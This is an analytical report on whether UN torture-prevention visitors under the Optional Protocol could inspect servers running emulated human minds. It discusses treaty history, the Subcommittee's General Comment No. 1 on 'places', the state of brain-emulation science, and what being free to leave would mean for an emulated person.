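# Inspecting servers for the mistreatment of emulated persons under the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture

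## How preventive visits work and what an emulated person would be

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture is a United Nations treaty, adopted in 2002 and in force since 2006, under which independent visitors inspect prisons, police stations and other places that people cannot leave at will. The visits are meant to prevent torture, so they require no prior complaint or suspicion. Whole brain emulation, which has not yet been achieved for any human being, would involve recording the structure and activity of a person's brain in enough detail for software to reproduce how it works. The resulting mind would run on a computer, and whoever controlled the computer would have more power over it than any jailer has over a prisoner. If a data center ran such minds, it would raise the question of whether the visitors could enter and what they could learn there.

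### From a banker's proposal to a treaty

The visiting system began with Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Geneva lawyer and private banker who retired early to work against torture. According to *Letting in the light* (2007), a history by the Association for the Prevention of Torture, which Gautier founded, he was inspired by Amnesty International's first campaign against torture, in 1973. He did not want to repeat Amnesty's work of documenting cases and denouncing governments. Instead, he studied the treaties and found that they firmly banned torture but gave nobody an effective way to check compliance. In *Torture* (1980), a booklet by MacDermot, Gautier and colleagues arguing for visits, he gave Uruguay and Guinea as examples. Both had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids torture, but their political prisoners were no better off.

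The usual response to a breach is a complaint to an international body, which hears both sides. Gautier thought this worked well enough for minor violations but badly for torture. An accused government has a right to call witnesses and challenge the accuser's, so a decision takes years, while a prisoner is in most danger in the first hours, days and weeks after arrest. The charge is also so shaming that the government turns to its allies for support, and the case becomes a diplomatic matter. Niall MacDermot, then head of the International Commission of Jurists, estimated that a complaints procedure Sweden was proposing would probably take one to two years or more. The government would have six months to comment, the complainant would reply, and a committee would deliberate in closed meetings.

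Gautier modelled his alternative on the work of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The Geneva Conventions give its delegates a right to visit prisoners of war, and Gautier credited those visits with securing humane treatment for protected prisoners even under the Third Reich. Visits work partly because, as the ICRC's *The struggle against torture* puts it, the mere physical presence of outsiders can often prevent ill-treatment. The Red Cross had no right to visit political prisoners, however. Its delegates needed a government's permission, and governments usually kept them away from interrogation centres. Gautier wanted states to consent once, by treaty, to visitors entering any place of detention without notice. MacDermot cited Greece in 1971 and Iran in 1977–78, where the Red Cross had reached police stations and interrogation centres and torture had declined markedly.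 The evidence available to the founders was therefore thin, since it came from one of the plan's sponsors and covered two cases without figures.

The Swiss government rejected the idea in June 1977 as idealistic and a possible risk to the Red Cross, although the Red Cross had already publicly supported it. Christian Dominicé, the law professor who chaired the first drafting group, conceded, "We are asking for a little and a lot at the same time." Governments had only to permit visits, but those visits would expose what they most wanted to hide. The United Nations was by then starting work on a general convention against torture, and MacDermot persuaded Gautier to turn the plan into an optional protocol, an add-on treaty that willing states could join without holding up the rest. Costa Rica submitted the draft in March 1980, on condition that nobody examine it until the convention was finished.

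The Council of Europe acted before the UN, adopting its own Convention for the Prevention of Torture in 1987, a year after Gautier's death. The convention came into force in February 1989 and set up a committee of independent experts, the CPT, with a mandate to visit police stations, prisons, psychiatric hospitals and airport transit zones. According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture, the drafters put "prevention" in the title to distinguish the committee's work from that of the European Court of Human Rights, which judges cases. In its *16th General Report*, the CPT also traced the UN treaty to Gautier and praised his "inventiveness and tenacity".

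A United Nations working group spent ten years on the text, arguing over costs, reservations and whether visitors could enter without asking first. The delegates acknowledged only late in the talks that one international body could not monitor every place of detention in every member state. In 2001 Mexico proposed that each state also be required to set up its own visiting body. Many delegations doubted that a body created by a government to inspect its own prisons would be independent, and the European Union made a counter-proposal that relied on the international body. The final text provides for both international and national bodies. The General Assembly adopted it on 18 December 2002 by 127 votes to 4, with 42 abstentions.

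### The two visiting bodies

Article 1 of the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office printing, 2006) establishes "a system of regular visits undertaken by independent international and national bodies". The international body is the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture. Its 25 members are experts in fields such as criminal law, prison administration and the treatment of detainees. The member states elect them for four years, and no two may come from the same country. They serve as individuals, not as government delegates. At least two members make each visit, and they may bring outside specialists from a standing roster.

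The national body is the national preventive mechanism, which each state must have in place within a year of joining. The state must fund it and guarantee its independence, but may choose its form. Some states name several existing organisations. The United Kingdom has 21, according to the UK National Preventive Mechanism's *Factsheet* (2026), a mixture of volunteers who visit often and professional inspectorates that visit periodically. The government designated the mechanism in 2009, although the treaty's deadline for the United Kingdom was in 2007.

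The national mechanisms make most of the visits. *Detained or Not Detained*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, counts 94 member states, nearly 80 national mechanisms and a little over 100 Subcommittee visits in almost two decades, or about one visit per member state on average. Much of the Subcommittee's value therefore comes from its second task, which is to train and advise the national mechanisms and to press governments to strengthen them. The Subcommittee and the national mechanisms may communicate in confidence, without going through the government. Both have the right to enter places of detention, see the records and interview detainees in private. In this report, "visiting body" means either one when the distinction doesn't matter.

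### Recommendations instead of a verdict

Suppose that officers at a police station beat suspects in an interview room that no camera covers. A criminal court would need proof that a particular officer struck a particular suspect. If someone complained to the UN Committee against Torture, the expert body that supervises the Convention itself, the Committee would consider whether the state had broken its obligations to that person. A visiting body would inspect the room and could recommend a camera, prompt access to a lawyer and a doctor, and a register of everyone who goes in and out, even if it never found out who had been beaten there.

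After a visit, the Subcommittee sends its recommendations to the government in confidence. The government must examine them and discuss how to carry them out, and it must hold the same dialogue with its own national mechanism. The Subcommittee's report stays confidential unless the government asks for it to be published. If the government publishes part of it, the Subcommittee may release the whole. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve matters, the Subcommittee can turn to the Committee against Torture, which may, by majority vote and after hearing the government, publish the report or make a public statement. The treaty has no heavier sanction and doesn't provide for findings of guilt, compensation or prosecution. As EJIL: Talk! explains, it adds no new right or complaints procedure to the Convention, only a means of carrying out the duty to prevent torture that states already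 have. Courts and complaints bodies continue to work alongside it.

MacDermot defended the secrecy by arguing that a government facing no public accusation has no reason to stall and some reason to cooperate. Gautier's committee followed the same reasoning when a conference in 1983 asked it to host SOS Torture, a network for denouncing cases. It declined because it thought one organisation could not both denounce a government and persuade it to accept visits.

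Under this bargain, victims get no redress, and the public may never hear what the visitors found. MacDermot also wrote, in his booklet with colleagues, that "everything, of course, depends upon the good faith of the government concerned". If officials kept the visitors at the gate while moving the victims and the equipment, the visitors would learn little. MacDermot replied that such obstruction would be obvious and that the committee could expose it. This works only if emptying the cells takes long enough for someone to notice, which is a fair assumption about a building full of prisoners.

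### What it would take to emulate a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A *simulation* matches what a system does, by whatever means. An *emulation* matches it by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may copy the person's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. A chatbot built from a dead relative's messages is therefore not an emulated person, however convincing its conversation.

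To emulate a brain, researchers first record the activity of its neurons while it is alive. They then map the wiring, which destroys the brain, so a person emulated this way would have no living original. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. Next, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, adjust them until the model reproduces the recorded activity, and test it against recordings they held back. Finally, they connect the model to a real or virtual body so that it can sense and act.

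Nobody knows how much detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues say that glial cells, hormones, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond) and the rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken might all matter, but current models leave most of them out. The table gives their account of five species as of September 2025.

| Species | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
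|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half | Virtual worms with basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Complete for the adult | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% | Mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, 1% of the brain | Detailed pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
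| Human | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Very small clinical samples | Human-sized test runs with simplified neurons |

In the human sample, people had fully checked 104 neurons out of about 16,000. Images of an entire human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

Most of the news since then has been about the fly, though work on fish and mice continues. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It is the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, and has more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). The nerve cord matters because it carries the signals that move the body. Programmers soon began connecting the map to video games, and one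 Reddit user worried that people were torturing the virtual fly.

Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, "We have not uploaded flies". The model that seemed to play a rhythm game in the best-known clip had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay or the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers have to guess or fit these values. In the simplest published fly model, every neuron has identical properties, and the strength of all the connections is set by one global constant that the researchers found by trial and error.

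In the spring, Eon Systems, of San Francisco, had made the stronger claim that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and showed it steering a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* put the model at over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, but Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported on a preprint, released two weeks after the announcement, in which a network based on a roundworm's wiring drove a virtual fly's body. If a worm's wiring can drive a fly's body, then the trained software between brain and body probably produces much of the movement, and a lifelike fly on a screen is poor evidence that a fly's brain is controlling it. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a November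 study of fly models, says that a connectome "describes possibility, not sufficiency".

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of an insect, but they have not faithfully emulated one, and emulating a human is much further off.

### Instances, snapshots and subjective time

An emulated person is someone whose mind runs as software that reproduces how a particular human brain works. The *host* is whoever controls the machines that run this software. From here on, for the sake of argument, an emulated person counts as a "person" in the treaty's sense.

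An emulated person, unlike a human body, can be copied, stored and restarted. An *instance* is one running copy of an emulated person, and the same person may have several at once. A *snapshot* is a stored record from which the host can start an instance. Nothing runs in a snapshot, so no time passes for the person stored in it. Suppose a host saves a snapshot on Monday night and starts two instances from it on Tuesday morning. Both remember Monday, but by noon they have different memories of Tuesday morning. If the host mistreats one of them, the other has no memory of it.

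*Subjective time* is time as the emulated person experiences it, and it need not match the clock. At 1,000 times human speed, a minute on the clock is almost 17 hours of subjective time, an hour is nearly six weeks, and a day is about two years and nine months. The first week after an arrest, when Gautier thought prisoners most needed protection, would pass in about ten minutes on the clock. A complaint that took two years to decide would take two thousand years of subjective time. The host could also run the person at a thousandth of human speed, so that a day-long visit would seem to them to last under a minute and a half.

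### One building, 10,000 people

One example recurs below. A firm owns a single building in a country that has joined the Optional Protocol. Its servers run 10,000 emulated persons at 1,000 times human speed, each as a single instance unless otherwise stated. The firm is their host and keeps their snapshots. Together they live through about 27,000 years in one calendar day, compared with about 27 years for 10,000 prison inmates.

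No existing building could hold the firm's emulated persons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million arithmetic operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Scaling by neuron count alone to the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain gives between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations a second for one person at ordinary speed, and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The firm would need ten million times as many operations a second and ten thousand times as much memory. The example assumes that both the hardware and the neuroscience exist.

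## Whether a server can be a "place"

The visiting bodies can enter the firm's building only if Article 4 of the Optional Protocol covers it. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture (Optional Protocol)* (2026) obliges each member state, in Article 4(1), to allow visits to "any place under its jurisdiction and control" where people "are or may be deprived of their liberty". A public authority must have ordered or instigated the deprivation of liberty, or consented or acquiesced to it. Even if the firm's emulated persons were not free to leave and the government had knowingly let the firm keep them, the visitors would still have to show that this happens in a "place".

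The treaty never defines "place", and a definition is hardly necessary for human prisoners. A prisoner's body, the walls around it and the guards who control it are all in one spot, so a visitor who finds one finds the others. For an emulated person, the equivalents may not share a location. The computation may run in one city, the person may seem to be in a simulated room with no physical location, and the employee who can switch it all off may be at home with a laptop.

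### Aircraft, hotels and police cordons

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture set out its reading of Article 4 in June 2024, in *General comment No. 1 (2024) on article 4 of the Optional Protocol*, its first guidance of this kind. It declined to give a closed list of places because a list would restrict the treaty and so contradict it. It wrote that the concept is "not fixed or limited" and takes in new situations as they arise. What matters is whether people are free to leave, not the place's official name, its status in national law, the type of facility or the length of the stay.

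General Comment No. 1 also covers places that currently confine nobody. The words "may be" in Article 4 already cover an empty police cell. The Subcommittee goes a little further, claiming access wherever people "currently are, previously were or potentially may be" deprived of liberty, and it lets the visiting bodies decide which places qualify. On this reading, a data center that held only snapshots would also count if it had the hardware to start instances from them.

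Some places where humans are deprived of liberty have very little in common with a prison. National mechanisms have visited aeroplanes, and the Subcommittee counts deportation flights as such places, even though the aircraft may leave the country within the hour. National mechanisms have also visited hotels that governments used for compulsory quarantine during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a hotel was a place of deprivation of liberty only while guests could not check out, though the building itself did not change. The most unusual case is kettling, in which police surround demonstrators and keep them in a small area. The officers form the only boundary, which can move and is gone by evening. As EJIL: Talk! explains, deprivation of liberty can therefore be "a situation which may change over time".

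Commenting on the draft, the Australian National Preventive Mechanism (2023) asked what the Subcommittee meant by a "setting" or a "situation", as opposed to a place or facility, and suggested kettling as an example. It also quoted a guide to the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which accepts only that crowd containment could, in particular circumstances, be an unjustified deprivation of liberty. The final text includes kettling as an example but does not define either term.

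The Subcommittee's own visits are more conventional than its doctrine. The *Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2025) records visits to more than 170 places in 2024, including 58 prisons and 69 police stations. The rest were institutions such as psychiatric hospitals, migrant centres and drug rehabilitation centres. The unusual cases come mostly from the national mechanisms. Deportation flights and police cordons stretch the word "place", but a visitor can still go to a location and find a person with a human body there.

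### The paragraph on digital spaces

Paragraph 54 of General Comment No. 1 is the only paragraph that mentions places without bodies in them. It begins with the pandemic, when people in compulsory quarantine had to use certain technologies that affected their liberty and "in some instances, led to them being deprived" of it. The Subcommittee then adds, with the word "Similarly", that "digital, non-physical spaces" have emerged and that it is now possible to use "digital environments for meting out treatment" that Articles 1 and 16 of the Convention against Torture prohibit. Article 1 defines torture, and Article 16 covers other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

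On a strong reading, this means that a virtual setting can be a place of deprivation of liberty. The Subcommittee calls it a "space", compares it with technology that deprived people of their liberty, and puts the paragraph in a part of the document about the places visitors go to. The next paragraph, on how to decide whether something is such a place, opens with "Consequently", as if the remark about digital spaces were one of the reasons for what follows. The EJIL: Talk! post leans this way, but cautiously. Although it otherwise praises the document for its clarity, it describes the Subcommittee as only "hinting" that digital spaces may give rise to deprivation of liberty within the meaning of Article 4.

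The weak reading takes the paragraph to be about flesh-and-blood people harmed by digital means. Its best support is the sentence itself, which concerns prohibited *treatment* and doesn't mention confinement. An official can mistreat people online without detaining them, and Articles 1 and 16 apply whether or not the victim is in custody. In the sentence, a digital environment is also a tool that someone uses. A tracking app on a quarantined traveller's phone, for example, helped to keep them in a hotel room, not in the phone. The long list of examples just before paragraph 54 contains nothing digital.

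If the *Torture Journal* is a guide, most people now working on technology and torture have the second kind of case in mind. *Coercion without contact*, a 2026 editorial by the journal's editor, Perez-Sales, counts "digital and hybrid environments" among the sites of coercion, along with prisons, protests and borders. All the victims it describes are human beings with bodies. Ankle tags and geo-fencing extend custody into the home, "smart" prisons replace family visits with screens, and police use facial recognition to trace protesters long after a march. Perez-Sales wants national preventive mechanisms to learn how to assess such environments, including online ones, but doesn't discuss Article 4. The editorial uses "site" as a term of analysis, because surveillance in a refugee camp and surveillance at home do different kinds of harm, and not as a legal definition of a place that visitors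 may enter.

The weak reading seems to explain the sentence's meaning better, though the strong one explains more of the surrounding text. The choice between them hardly matters for human detainees. If guards forced a prisoner into a virtual reality headset and tormented them there, visitors could enter the cell and take off the headset, whether or not the virtual world was a second place of detention. The choice would matter for an emulated person only if visitors had no physical location to enter, but there always is one because software has to run on physical hardware.

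### Four candidates for the place

The place could be the building, the machine, the simulated surroundings, or the host's control over the file. In the simplest case, where the firm has one data center, the building is the easiest to defend. It has an address and a door, and the physical events that produce 10,000 minds happen inside it. The machine would identify the place more exactly, since the same building might also run a bank's payroll. But even in one hall, the firm would probably have to spread each person over many servers, because no present-day server holds anything like the one to three petabytes of memory that each person needs.

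The simulated room is a poor candidate for the "place" because the host can change or remove it at will. An emulated person asked where they were would most likely describe the room, perhaps as a cell or an office. If a locked door in the simulation is what stops them from leaving, the room also looks like the "custodial setting" in the treaty's definition of deprivation of liberty. But the host can redraw the room from one second to the next, put people from several data centers in it together, or remove it and leave someone in silence and darkness. If the room were the place, that person would not be in a place at all, and the visitors would have no right to reach one of the people who most needed them.

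The host is dangerous because its control over the file lets it run, pause, copy and delete the person. Using that control to identify a place of detention has some support in General Comment No. 1, where the Subcommittee gives more weight to the status of the people held than to the label on the building. The Subcommittee also cites the Committee against Torture's view that a state's duties extend to situations where it has direct or indirect "control over persons in detention". However, control is a relationship, so it doesn't give visitors a location to inspect. An administrator might exercise it from a laptop at home, where visitors would find none of the 10,000 people.

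*An emulation split across three sites.* Suppose the host computes a person's sight and hearing at one site, their memory at another and everything else at a third, all in the same country. No building or machine then contains a whole person. The host's lawyers could argue that the visitors had found three collections of brain parts and no place of detention. But neither the simulated room nor the host's control is divided. The sensible answer is to treat the three buildings as one place with three entrances, because the same host runs them together to produce one person. A prison with cells and an infirmary on separate plots of land is still one prison. The comparison is imperfect because no prisoner is ever in both at once, but it is hard to see why dividing a person among buildings should put them beyond the reach of visitors who could have entered any one of those buildings if it had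 held the whole person.

Splitting an emulation between sites would also limit how fast it could run. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal between sites 100 kilometres apart takes half a millisecond. That delay would make little difference to a mind running at human speed, but at 1,000 times that speed it would last half a second of subjective time. This is far longer than signals take to cross a brain, and the software would have to keep pausing to wait for them. To keep the delay under ten milliseconds of subjective time, the host would have to put its sites within two kilometres of each other. An emulation could therefore run across three cities, but probably not at 1,000 times human speed.

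If an emulation is moved every hour, the building and the machine keep changing, but the simulated room may look the same and the person may not notice the moves. The closest human case is a detainee in transit, whom General Comment No. 1 covers even if the stop is very short. For one of the firm's emulated persons, an hour is nearly six weeks of subjective time, longer than many suspects spend in a police station. Each building would qualify as a place while the person was there, and would still qualify afterwards, as a place where people may be held, if the host was likely to use it again.

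The legal problem has an answer, but visitors still need to know where to go. Article 20(a), quoted in the Australian National Preventive Mechanism's submission, gives national mechanisms a right to know how many places of detention there are and where. An hourly list of where each person was would be out of date almost as soon as anyone read it. A list of every site the host uses would be more useful, and it may be short, because moving people between sites takes so much bandwidth. To transfer one to three petabytes within an hour, the host would need a connection of roughly two to seven terabits per second for each person, unless it kept a nearly complete copy at every site and sent only the changes. Those copies would be snapshots, and on the Subcommittee's reading of "may be" they would help to make each site a place.

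If an emulated person has a robot body, much depends on where the computer is. If the robot carries it, there is no data center to inspect, and there may be no simulated surroundings either, because the person sees the real street. The machine is then the best candidate for a "place", and the robot resembles the vehicles, ships and aeroplanes on the Subcommittee's list. It would be odd, though, to call the robot a place of detention merely because the person can't leave it, since human beings can't leave their bodies either and nobody thinks this deprives them of liberty. The robot might instead count as a place of detention because someone else can stop it, lock its legs or restore an earlier snapshot.

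If the computer stays in a data center and steers the robot by radio, the person will feel that they are wherever the robot is. They might be walking through a park while the host, in a building 50 kilometres away, could freeze them in mid-step. Visitors who met the robot could have a valuable conversation with the person, but they would learn nothing about other instances or about what the host did when the robot was switched off. The host can do harm from the data center, so the right to enter has to cover it, even if visitors interview the person through the robot.

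In all three cases the visitors need two of the candidates, the host's control and the hardware. They use the host's control to identify which hardware belongs to the same confinement, then visit that hardware in the building or robot that contains it. Once there, they can inspect the simulated surroundings, much as they would inspect the cells in a prison.

### Ordinary meaning and the weight of the guidance

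A government that wanted to keep inspectors out would probably begin with the ordinary meaning of "place". Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. In ordinary speech, a place where people are detained is somewhere a person can stand or lie down. The context supports this reading, since the treaty provides for visits and uses the phrase "custodial setting" to define deprivation of liberty. The states that adopted the text in 2002 agreed to open up buildings with people in them. On this view, a treaty's purpose can help to choose among a word's existing meanings but can't add a new one.

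The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture relies on the same article but emphasizes its last part. The Optional Protocol exists to prevent torture through visits to all places of deprivation of liberty, so an interpretation that excludes some of them would defeat the treaty and could not be in good faith. The Subcommittee had already applied this method to the words that follow "place". The English text has "jurisdiction *and* control", but the French has "jurisdiction *or* control", and all six language versions are equally authoritative. The Subcommittee chose "or" because the interpretation that does most for prevention should prevail.

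In that instance, the appeal to purpose resolved a real conflict between two texts. The Subcommittee identifies no such conflict over "place", and if the widest reading were always chosen, the word would soon exclude nothing. The argument from purpose is therefore weak support for calling a simulated room a place. It is much stronger support for calling the data center one, since a data center is a place in the ordinary sense. The only doubt is whether the emulated persons are located there.

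An emulated person has no body outside the server hall, except perhaps a robot. Everything that happens to them happens because of events in the hall, and whoever controls the hall can stop it. A sceptic might answer that they are no more in the hall than two people on the telephone are in the exchange, but the callers have bodies elsewhere and would lose only the connection if the exchange burned down. Article 4 covers places where people are deprived of their liberty, and "in the server hall" is a natural answer to the question of where the firm does this. The objection from ordinary meaning looks rather weak against a claim to enter this one building, though it would defeat a claim to inspect cyberspace in general.

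Even so, the Subcommittee's opinion doesn't bind governments or courts. The Subcommittee describes General Comment No. 1 as "authoritative guidance", while the Australian National Preventive Mechanism called the draft a "technical guidance document". The Subcommittee was also interpreting the extent of its own powers, which calls for some caution because it may have read them generously. But it spent four years on the text and consulted governments, national mechanisms, academics and survivors of torture. It received more than 70 written submissions, according to a press release carried by Scoop (2024), a New Zealand news site. Alkarama, a human rights organisation, describes general comments as essential documents in its litigation, so they do reach the people who decide cases.

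The Committee against Torture also backed the guidance when it met the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture in November 2024. According to the Subcommittee's annual report, the Committee's members reacted positively and promised to promote the guidance. This supports the broad approach but adds little support for paragraph 54, since the report's account of the meeting doesn't mention digital spaces.

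Australia's record suggests how a government might resist. It ratified the Optional Protocol in 2017 but divided places of detention into "primary" and "secondary", and wanted its national mechanism to prioritize the primary places. In 2022 the Committee against Torture objected that this left several places outside the mechanism's mandate, contrary to Article 4. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Draft General Comment on Article 4 of Optional Protocol* (2023) endorsed the Subcommittee's argument from good faith and contrasted it with the government's approach. That dispute concerned human detainees, and nobody doubted where they were held.

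A visiting body that relied only on General Comment No. 1 might well be refused entry to the firm's premises. The Subcommittee reports that some national mechanisms have had trouble entering places because their own country's legislation defined their mandate too narrowly. A security guard, and later a judge, would probably look first at that legislation. If emulated persons ever exist, a national law that expressly covers the computers running them would do more to secure access than paragraph 54.

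## What being free to leave would mean for an emulated person

Even a national law that expressly covered data centers would let inspectors in only where someone was, or might be, unable to leave. Article 4(2) of the Optional Protocol defines deprivation of liberty as detention, imprisonment or placement in a public or private custodial setting that a person "is not permitted to leave at will". A prisoner can leave by walking out, but an emulated person stops running without a computer. It is therefore unclear what a request to leave would mean for an emulated person, and whether anyone could run them without detaining them.

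### Free in law and in fact

Freedom to leave is the deciding test in General Comment No. 1. For the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, a person is free to leave only if they can do so in practice and without being exposed to serious human rights violations. Someone who may leave a shelter at any hour, but would be seized by a militia waiting outside, is not free to leave. Neither is someone who has to stay for "physical, medical, economic or other reasons".

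The Subcommittee takes this furthest for people with disabilities. Many live in institutions without any legal order confining them, because they can't get the support they need to live elsewhere. It says visitors should check whether such support exists and, if it doesn't, treat the institution as a place of deprivation of liberty. On this view, people can lose their liberty even though nobody has locked a door or refused a request. This matters a great deal for an emulated person, who would need a computer to run on wherever they went.

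### From a psychiatric ward to the "acid test"

The best-known human cases come from the European Court of Human Rights. They concern the right to liberty in Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, not the Optional Protocol, but the Subcommittee cites several of them to support its own approach. The Court looks for confinement in a restricted space for a material time, no valid consent, and some state responsibility.

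*A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (Sales and Simler, 2026), a judgment of the UK Supreme Court, reviews the following two cases at length. In *H.L. v. the United Kingdom*, an autistic man who could neither agree nor object to treatment spent much of the second half of 1997 in a secure psychiatric hospital. For the first three months he was under no formal order, but staff regularly sedated him, kept his carers away, and would have detained him formally if he had tried to leave. In *Stanev v. Bulgaria*, a guardian placed a man with schizophrenia in a secure care home without consulting him. He could go out with the director's permission, but he once failed to return from leave, and he told psychiatrists that he wanted to live elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights found that both men had been deprived of their liberty, even though H.L. never tried to leave and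 Stanev was sometimes allowed out.

In 2014 the UK Supreme Court tried to set a simple rule for deciding whether someone is deprived of liberty. *Cheshire West* concerned three people who lacked the mental capacity to decide where to live and whose carers looked after them in the community. A majority of the judges held that people are deprived of liberty if they are under "continuous supervision and control" and "not free to leave", however comfortable they are and whether or not they object. By this "acid test", more than 400,000 people in the United Kingdom counted as deprived of liberty. Almost any emulated person would probably have met its first condition, since a host can record and alter everything they do.

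The Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* on 2 June 2026. British judges must now weigh factors including the type, duration and purpose of the restrictions, how normal the surroundings are and how closely the situation resembles a prison cell. They must also give weight to the person's own attitude. Someone who lacks legal capacity can still validly consent to their living arrangements if they have a basic understanding of them and show that they accept them. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, points out that nobody can appeal to the European Court, because the case didn't decide any individual's rights.

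Sales and Simler also held that people are not deprived of liberty merely because their own condition makes leaving impossible. They discussed a 12-year-old girl with profound disabilities who was under constant supervision and could neither leave nor form the wish to. They quoted Professor Eldergill's remark that "mere inability is not lack of freedom". In their view, whether the state had a duty to provide a wheelchair was a separate question.

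The ruling does not govern the Optional Protocol, and it fits poorly with General Comment No. 1. Article 4(2) of the Protocol depends on whether people are permitted to leave, so visitors may enter a locked building even if everyone in it is happy. The Subcommittee also counts missing support as a reason to call a setting a place of deprivation of liberty, whereas the UK court would look for coercion. The two definitions can differ because a deprivation of liberty requires a lawful procedure and access to a court under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but only gives visitors access under the Optional Protocol. A broad definition therefore does less harm under the Protocol.

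An emulated person's contentment would be especially poor evidence. H.L. was so compliant partly because he was sedated, and the UK judges accepted that compliance may mean little when drugs suppress objections. Government guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), adds that fear of consequences and perceived pressure may also stop people from expressing their wishes. A host might go further and edit a person so that they no longer wanted to leave. Bostrom and Shulman's list of tentative claims, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), warns that informed consent won't reliably protect even digital minds as capable as a human adult, particularly where someone has engineered the consent.

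### Ways out of a computer

An emulated person who wanted to get away from the firm might ask for a robot body, a transfer to another host, a pause, or deletion. Only some of these would leave them alive and outside the firm's control, which is what leaving means for a human detainee.

In a transfer, the firm would pause the person, take a snapshot and send it to a new host, which would start an instance from it. The firm would then delete its own copies. Sending a snapshot of one to three petabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take roughly 22 to 67 hours. The move would seem instantaneous to the paused person. If the firm instead left the original running at 1,000 times human speed during the transfer, the original would live through two and a half to nearly eight years before the copy woke up.

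Bostrom and Shulman think that "teleportation" between computers can preserve what matters to a person in survival, and that it need not be wrong if the person consents. They say the same of moves between parts of a single computer. One might object that the person who wakes up after a transfer is only a replica and that the original has died. That is hard to accept, because it seems to imply that the firm kills its residents whenever it moves them to other servers in the same hall. Still, a resident who sincerely believed that transfer was death would have little use for a right to it.

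A robot body would make an emulated person free to leave only if the firm no longer controlled the computer running them. If the firm's servers steered the robot, a day in town would be like one of Stanev's days out from the care home. If the robot carried the computer and the firm could not override it, the person could walk away. They would still need electricity and repairs, but so does a human being with a pacemaker, though less often.

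A pause only interrupts a person's stay, even if they choose it. They would wake up under the same host, which would decide when to wake them unless someone could hold it to a date. Deletion would end the stay by ending the person. A host that offers deletion as the only way out doesn't make its residents free to leave, just as a captain who refuses to dock doesn't make his passengers free to leave by letting them jump overboard. If the host kept a snapshot, it could start the person again, so deletion might not even be final.

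### Money, contracts and copies

Suppose the firm lets anyone transfer, but one resident can't afford another host. General Comment No. 1 includes economic reasons among those that can compel a person to stay, so this resident isn't free to leave. The same reasoning doesn't make a tenant who can't afford another flat her landlord's prisoner, because she can walk out and survive while she looks for somewhere else. An emulated person who left without another host would stop running.

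The price of leaving would depend partly on the speed at which the person ran. At a thousandth of human speed, they would need only 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 operations a second, but as much memory as before. They might be able to afford to live at that speed, but a century would pass outside during about five weeks of their own time, and they would lose touch with everyone who lived faster. It would be a stretch to call this a practical freedom to leave. The case against the firm would be stronger if it paid its residents nothing for their work or charged a large fee for transfers, because it would then have created the obstacle itself. That would be something like the coercion that the UK Supreme Court looks for.

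Suppose a woman signs a contract to stay with a hosting firm for ten years, and the scan then destroys her brain. The firm could argue that she came by choice. But the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture expressly includes people who entered a place voluntarily, and the European Court has repeatedly held that people don't lose their protection merely because they gave themselves up to detention. Article 4 is about whether she can leave now, and the contract is only evidence of what she wanted before the scan. If the emulated woman is a new person who merely remembers signing, she never agreed to stay.

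The length of the contract also matters. At 1,000 times human speed, a contract for ten calendar years would last 10,000 years of subjective time, and it is hard to believe that anyone could meaningfully consent to that. A short commitment is easier to defend. An airline passenger can't get off in mid-flight, but nobody thinks the airline has detained her. Similarly, the firm could reasonably refuse to interrupt a task that a resident had agreed to finish, if the task took an hour of subjective time.

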